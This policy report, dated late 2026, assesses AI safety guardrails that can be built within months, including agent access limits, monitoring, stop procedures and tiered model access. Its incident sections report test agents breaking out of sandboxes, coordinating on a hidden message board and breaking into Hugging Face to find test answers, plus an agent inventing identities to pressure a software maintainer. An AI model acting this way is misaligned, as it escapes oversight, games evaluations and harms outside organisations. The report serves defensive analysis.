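# AI safety guardrails that could be in place within a few months, and how to prioritise them

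## What counts as a guardrail that can be built in months

In AI safety, a guardrail is a technical limit, procedure or rule that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Some guardrails are software, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Others are arrangements between people, such as a company letting outsiders test a new system before it goes on sale, or a law requiring the company to report accidents. A company can switch off a risky feature in a day, but a national licensing system can take years because a legislature has to pass it and somebody then has to hire the inspectors. The leading companies release more capable systems every few weeks or months, so it matters which guardrails could be working soon.

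### Models, agents and weights

An AI model is a program that its developer trains rather than writes. During training, computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the program produces useful text, images or code. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model without the developer's limits. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so every request passes through computers the developer controls. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of theirs private.

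A chatbot answers when a person writes to it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched personal agents called "dots" in September 2026. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot runs all the time and acts without a prompt. It watches the user's email and calendar for changes, browses websites on its own cloud computer and, with permission, signs in to the user's accounts. It can also pay for purchases, but OpenAI has built in a guardrail that requires the user to confirm every payment.

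A developer can use a model inside the company as soon as training ends. This internal use often starts before any public release, and it includes research on the next model. Public release can also happen in stages. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all customers and, on the same day, released Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A developer can therefore put different guardrails around the same weights, with strict limits for one customer and loose limits for another.

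### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar kind is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI that gives an idea of the cost. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches every user, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch gave this task to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, in an offline test environment. Without human input, the model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

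An agent with a legitimate task may also take steps its user never approved, even when nobody intends harm. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that some frontier models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in 2026. Vetting customers does little to prevent this, because the customer has done nothing wrong, but limiting what the agent can access does help.

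The third kind of harm is theft of the model. A thief who copies the weights gets the capabilities without the filters, customer checks or monitoring, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. This puts the thief in roughly the same position as any user of an open-weight model. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites the International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 independent experts, as saying that once a developer has released the weights, others can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring.

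Policy proposals often sort the risks by subject instead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Cyberattacks and biological weapons mostly involve misuse, and loss of control mostly involves agents. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes separate security standards to protect model weights from theft.

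### What "within a few months" means

Companies and governments often announce a guardrail long before it works in practice. Lead time therefore runs from the decision to adopt a guardrail until it works, not until it is announced. A guardrail counts as achievable within a few months if it passes four tests.

1. **It works within about six months.** The White House's SI Force, a body that deals with the most advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report. A signed contract would meet that deadline. The guardrail, however, is the audit, and it only starts to work when the auditors have examined a model and somebody acts on what they found.

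2. **The people and tools exist.** A rule that depends on a method nobody has yet invented, such as a fully reliable way to read a model's intentions, fails this test however urgent the need. Staff can be as scarce as methods. A large company can at least move people: Anthropic has already shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A new government office has to recruit from outside.

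3. **Someone already has the power to order it.** This can be a chief executive, a regulator or a minister. If the power depends on a bill that has not passed, the lead time includes the time to pass the bill, and nobody can say in advance how long that is.

4. **Someone can check that it works.** The check may be a test result, a record of what an agent did, or a report by an outsider with access. Without one, a guardrail may exist only on paper.

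Three cases from late 2026 get different results on the four tests. OpenAI has restricted GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI runs the computers and the vetting process, it needs nobody's permission, and an outsider can at least test the restriction by trying to get access without approval. The restriction passes all four tests, although a failed sign-up alone wouldn't show that the vetting catches a skilled impostor.

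Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a frontier model before using the model in research on future models. The company can introduce this rule immediately and needs little equipment for it. Verifying compliance is harder, because using a model inside a company leaves few traces outside it. Someone with access to internal records would have to check, and Anthropic already works with evaluators who have such access.

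The proposed MONITOR Act would require frontier models to have a federal licence before release. This does not count as a guardrail that can be built in months, because nobody yet has the power to require the licence and the regulator that would issue it does not exist.

The six-month limit is a convention. A guardrail that takes eight months may still be worth building, and work on it can start now. A partial version of a guardrail may also meet the limit when the full version doesn't. For example, one company could pause for 14 days without the act of Congress that a longer pause for all companies needs.

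### Three routes to a guardrail

A guardrail can come from a company's own decision, an existing government power, or a new law. How long it takes to put in place often depends more on which of these is used than on the technical work.

The fastest guardrail is usually a company's own decision, because the people who decide also run the systems. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the reasons were better protection of the weights and better alignment, and that a security incident was not the cause. Anthropic needed no outside approval for the delay of at least six weeks, but this also means that no outside body can stop a company from reversing such a decision when a competitor gets ahead. Amodei argues that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough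 to put the public at risk. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since a rule for all companies would spare Anthropic the cost of slowing down alone, but the argument does not depend on his motives.

A government power that already exists takes longer to use. Officials don't need a vote, but they have to establish that the power covers the case, write the order and give companies time to comply. Old powers also fit new problems badly. For example, the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and can tighten those restrictions, but they don't cover what an AI agent does on somebody's computer. The SI Force's deadline for auditors is fast by government standards. It falls about three months after the large AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline may be breaking a promise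 without breaking a law.

A new law takes the longest to put in place and can reach the furthest. In the United States, both chambers of Congress have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. An agency then writes detailed rules, hires staff and gives companies time to adapt. Three federal bills on frontier AI were under discussion in early December 2026, and one of them, the SAFE AI Act, was still a draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would run evaluations and could block dangerous models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the bills' prospects, but AP still expects them to be hard to pass, partly because Trump has objected to anything that could slow the industry. Amodei estimates that Congress can take several years to act. On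 that estimate, none of the three bills would produce a working guardrail within six months.

There were good reasons for some of the delay. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which California, New York and Illinois later passed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may again move faster than Congress. Once such a law is in force, guardrails that rely on it take less time to put in place.

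Waiting periods roughly illustrate what is lost by choosing guardrails that can be built quickly. Anthropic can start its own 14-day wait without anyone's approval. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei has proposed a federal law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. That wait would be four to six times as long and would bind every frontier developer. People disagree about how much regulation of this kind is right, and some members of Congress want to ban superintelligent AI outright.

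### Why lead time matters

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and Epoch AI puts the median time at the top at about seven weeks. At that rate, the leader would change three to four times in six months. However, some of the changes were between two models from the same company, and Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change, even one within the margin of error. Under a stricter rule, several of the leads would last moderately longer.

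The pace has not slowed since. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points on November 9, 2026, beating the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, which had 169. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second to Fable on a separate index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google released three models between November 10 and 18.

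Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises about seven points in six months, which is nearly the difference between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. If a guardrail is designed around one model's weaknesses and takes six months to build, a noticeably stronger model would therefore be in use by the time it is ready. A procedure that applies to each new model as it arrives stays useful for longer.

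A model can score high on the index without being competent at a job or dangerous. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Although the index is a fair measure of how soon a safety test may go out of date, it is a poor measure of how much harm a delay will do.

Limits on private models face another deadline, because open-weight models catch up within months. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best private ones by four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a company takes half a year to restrict a dangerous capability in its own model, people may by then be able to download a model with much the same capability. The restriction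 would still protect against later, stronger models, but it would have missed most of the time when it could have kept that capability scarce.

Each month of delay in building a guardrail carries some expected harm, called the guardrail's harm rate, which tends to grow with the number of people and firms that rely on the technology. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), and more than 1.2 billion by December. The growth was uneven. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI passed one billion in August and cited 1.2 billion by late September, and the company was still giving the same round figure in December. These numbers all come from OpenAI, and most of the use they reflect is presumably ordinary chat.

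*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey of how companies use AI, found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries and that 36 percent of respondents worked for the large organisations. Use within firms is still patchy. Only 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the function where agents are most common.

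The survey closed on June 8, three months before OpenAI launched its dots. At first only Pro subscribers and some business customers could use them. By December 2 they were available worldwide on the $20-a-month Plus plan, were on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and had gained the ability to sign in to websites and make payments. These changes took less than three months, about half the time the six-month test allows for a guardrail.

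## Limits on what AI agents can reach and do

An AI agent can do harm only through the systems it can reach and the permissions it holds there. Security teams have limited the access of staff and software for decades, so limiting agents mostly requires no new methods. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance issued in May 2026 by six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies the existing methods to agents. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That summer, agents under test at several AI developers and at a British government institute took unauthorised action against real organisations.

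### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not plan to release. It had switched off the usual filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and had no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. They downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent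 links to such tests.

Two staff members from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI never intended to exist, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Each agent was supposed to be working alone in its own sandbox. Flawed test questions made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

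On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured an outside tester's environment and left the connection open, so they did not have to break out. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the first incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach.

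Meta also had a test incident. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents reached external organisations. Cross calls all of them escapes, which fits OpenAI's case but not Anthropic's.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs (about 8 percent), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

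The rate varied widely between models, around an average of 8 percent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These numbers are small, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The models were also running without their usual filters. In OpenAI's follow-up experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The rates from these tests are therefore weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

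### Knowing which agents exist and what they can reach

The first measure is an inventory of running agents, with an owner and a list of permissions for each. It prevents forgotten or unauthorised agents from keeping unmonitored access. Any IT department can start one. The agencies recommend refusing access to every agent not on the list, and regularly comparing the list with the agents that are running. Inventories usually fail because they are incomplete. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites a survey by the software vendor AvePoint in which one in five organisations could not say whether employees were using unauthorised AI tools. AvePoint has a commercial interest in such findings, but AI developers have the same difficulty. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family, and on July 29 they found one more version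 still running.

When outbound network access is closed by default, an agent can connect only to destinations on an approved list. This keeps the agent's mistakes inside the organisation and makes it harder to send stolen data out. A developer can apply this restriction to its own tests, and a company can apply it to agents on its own computers. If an agent runs in a provider's cloud, the customer depends on the provider to offer settings that restrict access.

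The weak point is usually an exception to the restrictions. Anthropic's tester accidentally left a connection open. OpenAI had closed the direct connection, but its sandboxes still needed a shared service to download software, and agents got out through that service. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 after finding that agents had compromised it, and brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6 with the known flaw blocked. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

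A credential is a password or digital key that lets an agent into a system. The safest kind belongs to one agent, gives only the permissions its task requires and expires when the task ends, which limits the damage if someone steals it or the agent misuses it. The agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person using it. The organisation that owns the system can fix this by changing the assistant's permissions.

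Convenience usually undermines this measure, since a shared credential that never expires saves work. OpenAI had given many research workloads one such credential, and agents used it to set up their first message board without needing to exploit any flaw. They later got into Hugging Face partly with credentials that its users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Expiring credentials therefore also protect organisations that run no agents.

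### Caps and human approval

Caps on running time, spending and the number of agents stop an agent stuck in a loop and limit how many ways around an obstacle it can try. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work on an ExploitGym task, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Developers can set caps directly, and customers can set whichever ones their provider offers. A cap fails if it is too high ever to apply. It can also fail if it covers each agent separately, because 1,200 agents can do a great deal while each stays below its own limit.

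Human approval is meant for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying money or deleting records. OpenAI's dots already need approval for purchases. The agencies say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An organisation can require approval without the developer's help if it controls the system that carries out the action. For instance, a bank can hold a payment until a person confirms it.

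Approval fails when a dangerous action looks routine or reviewers get used to saying yes. The guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Careful reviewers also make mistakes. At Anthropic, people checking training environments sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

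A second model can take over part of the checking. OpenAI offers customers of its coding tool a mode in which another model reviews risky actions, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tested.

### Logs, alerts and a way to stop everything

Complete logs record what each agent did, which tools it used and when its permissions changed. They can help somebody notice a harmful action sooner, but they don't prevent the first one. The agencies want logs stored where agents cannot alter them. They also warn that agents produce huge, repetitive logs in which important entries are hard to find. Developers can record everything a model writes, including its reasoning, but an organisation that rents an agent may see only the agent's actions in its own systems, so it should log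 those itself.

The usual failure is that an alert arrives and nobody acts on it. OpenAI had several chances:

- On May 26, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On July 5, a second alert led responders to a serious compromise of the shared service. They repaired it, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and security tests resumed on July 7.

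The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI's tools had worked, but its staff had no rule for when to stop a test.

A stop procedure limits how long an incident lasts by setting out who may shut agents down, which systems to switch off and in what order. Each organisation can write its own, and customers mainly need to know how to revoke an agent's credentials and keep working without the agent. The agencies recommend testing response plans regularly, because an untested plan tends to stop only part of the activity.

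OpenAI took much longer than AISI to stop its runs after an alert in July. A new alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. They had fully blocked new runs by the next day. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert on July 28, but it had far fewer to stop, and its agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25.

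### How long the measures take to install

The agencies' guidance gives no lead times, so the estimates below are inferred from how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic acted in 2026. The estimates for organisations that only use agents are rougher.

| Measure | AI developer | Organisation that only uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | 2 to 6 weeks | 2 to 6 weeks for a first list |
| Closed outbound network | Days for one test environment, 2 to 3 months company-wide | 1 to 3 months on its own computers |
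| Short-lived credentials with few permissions | Days to replace one shared credential, 2 to 3 months company-wide | 1 to 3 months, longer with old software |
| Caps on time, spending and number | Days | Days, if the provider offers them |
| Human approval | 2 to 4 weeks | Days if the product has it, otherwise 1 to 2 months |
| Logs with staff to read alerts | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Rehearsed stop | Days for one test, 3 months or more company-wide | 2 to 4 weeks |

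OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads within about a day of the July 5 alert. The company-wide figures are based more on the work of Anthropic, which began a general security effort in early April 2026. It blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and retired old shared services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers from other work for this effort. Most organisations cannot spare that many people, but they have far fewer systems to secure.

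All seven measures can be in place within six months, at least in a basic form, but they could still miss some of the places where agents run. Anthropic's spring effort largely missed evaluations, especially those that outside testers ran, and the breaches happened there.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's emergency response was fast, but lasting changes took longer. In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The same day, OpenAI cut off outbound access for the affected research workloads and moved them into stronger sandboxes. When it published its report on August 26, OpenAI was still restricting network access across its research clusters and building a tool to halt tests throughout the company.

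OpenAI has expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this rule may be the most useful change. Under it, staff should have stopped the test after the June 27 alert, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it worked this out with hindsight, when it already knew what to look for.

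Anthropic made its main changes in about a month. It built a classifier that monitors tests as they run and sorts an agent's actions into allowed and suspicious. When an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to block internet access by default, check that it is blocked before every test, and confirm that each task has a solution. Testers should tell a model what it must not do, rather than make claims about its surroundings that may be false.

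AISI promised tighter network controls and live monitoring for its cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed and accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, but did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### Whether incidents continued

Incidents continued after these changes. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and its complaint alleges that during a training run on September 20 an agent left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours. No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting problems but had not yet connected detection to an automatic stop. In July, about eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led to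 the discovery.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a milder case, which OpenAI disclosed on November 18. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them.

It is hard to tell whether such incidents became rarer. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That count probably includes many minor events, and it rises when companies search their records more thoroughly. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but it had publicly reported 27 cases. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It points to its new stop mechanisms and round-the-clock response, and argues that every large developer faces the same risks, according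 to Inc. Russia.

### The cost to legitimate work

Agents are useful because of what they can reach, so every limit makes them less useful. OpenAI had allowed its shared service because many research tasks require downloading software. AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with a model, and a test without internet access measures that less well. Anthropic's product teams paused most new features during the spring security effort.

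For organisations that only use agents, the agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks would rule out many of the uses companies are paying for. The agencies accept this and put containing risk ahead of efficiency until security methods mature. They also recommend a less restrictive approach, starting each agent with few permissions and adding more as it proves reliable. Requiring approval disrupts work least when it covers only a few serious actions. Confirming a payment takes a person seconds, but confirming every web page an agent opens would remove most of the reason for using the agent.

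### Whether the limits weaken as models improve

A more serious objection is that these limits will stop working as models get better at finding flaws. The Hugging Face breach supports this objection, because the agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the shared service knew about, and when OpenAI blocked one they found another. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance. Training can also accidentally teach a model to hide its reasoning, which weakens monitors that rely on reading it. Anthropic discovered that it had used models' reasoning in a way that carries this risk in a fraction of its training runs, and has since added protections.

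Anthropic's and AISI's agents used connections that people had left open, and closing those connections would have blocked the route they took. This does not prove that a closed network would have stopped them, since they had no need to attack one. However, Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its standard sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems.

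Developers can also use stronger models to look for weaknesses before an agent finds them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to do. But the search can miss flaws, and an agent needs only one. OpenAI addresses this by using several independent barriers, so that a single flaw is not enough. However, barriers that look separate can easily depend on the same component, as OpenAI's own shared service shows.

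The objection is less pressing for most organisations, because their agents run with the developer's filters in place and ordinary mistakes such as excessive permissions are a more immediate danger than an unknown flaw. For developers testing their strongest models without filters, these limits mainly slow an agent down, and how much that helps depends on how quickly somebody stops the test after an alert.

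## Limits on who can use a model or copy it

Restricting what an agent can reach does little against a customer who wants to attack somebody, because that customer will not apply the restrictions. The developer therefore has to decide who may use a model's dangerous functions. It can enforce that decision only while it controls every copy of the model, so it also has to prevent theft of the weights. Even then, most of the benefit disappears once somebody publishes a similarly capable open-weight model.

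### How tiered access works

Tiered access means giving different users different functions of the same model. The developer first sorts the functions by how dangerous they would be if misused. This is difficult in cybersecurity, because both defenders and attackers begin by looking for flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled programs, because that is more commonly an attacker's technique.

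The developer then checks who is asking and why. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, lets organisations apply for their teams and individuals verify their identity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's separate programme for biologists also reviews what an organisation plans to do with the model. A government can decide who gets access instead. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, only organisations approved by the US government could use it, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Nobody should leave the check to the model, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model.

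Each tier needs its own filters. In Fable 5.1, a small detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate AI model. The results from both determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's products. OpenAI also uses a fast classifier to pick out biology and cybersecurity content, then a slower model to judge the response. Checking in two stages saves money because the more expensive check runs on only a small part of the traffic.

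Logs let a developer detect misuse that no single request would show, because a user can split an attack into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions or accounts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring that all traffic on its most capable class of models, including traffic from business customers, be stored for 30 days. It promised to use the records only for safety. Some customers pay for a promise that their data won't be retained. OpenAI has kept its commitments of this kind, and as a result it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

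The developer must also be able to restrict or revoke access. OpenAI can monitor a suspicious account more closely, apply stricter filters to it, cut off its biology or cybersecurity functions, or ban it. Targeting one person is harder when a business builds the model into a product that thousands of people use. The business can attach an identifier to each end user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against that user without cutting off everyone else.

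### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026 to a limited group of organisations in Daybreak. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get it within days. Even this short wait annoyed users enough that chief executive Sam Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

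OpenAI limits what users can do with Astra by access tier. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw. A small group of testers got the full cybersecurity functions. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed in this group before opening a middle tier, Daybreak Blue, to more defenders.

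In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, while Astra with Daybreak Blue, the middle tier, completed 92 percent. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Daybreak Blue still withholds the most advanced work, and completed only 3.5 percent of requests for it in a separate test.

A further tier, Daybreak Red, covers that work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered in that tier in August, responded to 95 percent of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 percent. An impostor who gets through the vetting, or a thief who takes over a defender's account, receives the same functions as a real defender. To reduce the risk of account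 theft, OpenAI requires individual members to switch on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The two models have identical weights, so tests of Mythos 5.1 indicate what Fable 5.1 could do without its filters. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against the JavaScript engine of an outdated version of Firefox, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. On Fable 5.1, the filters triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 customers get roughly the cybersecurity performance of Opus 4.8.

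In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, to around 50 organisations (Dataconomy, 2026). It needed about two months to build filters it considered strong enough for the public, and released Fable 5 to everyone on June 9. A standard application process for vetted users took longer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had no clear timeline for one. In September Anthropic still expected to add Mythos 5.1 to its verification programme for security professionals "in the near future". A hand-picked list of partners is therefore by far the fastest form of tiered access, but it leaves out most people with a good reason to use the model.

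Anthropic has partly got around this with Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all Claude Enterprise customers. They get some of the benefit of the restricted model without being able to give it arbitrary instructions.

Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at launch. It keeps the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash in a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. So a government that wanted to require tiered access could copy an existing practice.

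### How often the filters are wrong

A filter can block a legitimate request or allow a dangerous one. The best published figures cover biology, where OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, both tested Astra. OpenAI also tested whether Astra could resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The table shows their results as error rates.

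| Test | Model | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, biology, with safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 33.8% |
| SecureBio, biology, with safeguards | GPT-6 Astra | 4.7% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI, biology, model without outside filters | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 5.7% of severe requests |
| OpenAI, biology, model without outside filters | GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 0.2% of severe requests |
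| OpenAI, cyber jailbreaks, model without outside filters | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not measured | 41% |
| OpenAI, cyber jailbreaks, model without outside filters | GPT-6 Astra | Not measured | 8.5% |

SecureBio and OpenAI used different requests and standards, so their rates are not comparable. SecureBio also notes that the answers it counts as wrongly allowed vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

Small error rates matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 biology requests are dangerous. At SecureBio's rates, GPT-5.6 Sol would let 34 of them through and wrongly block about 1,000 legitimate requests. Astra would let 17 through and wrongly block about 4,700. Stopping 17 more dangerous requests would therefore mean wrongly blocking about 3,700 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the 17 could lead to an epidemic, but not if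 they all came from curious students.

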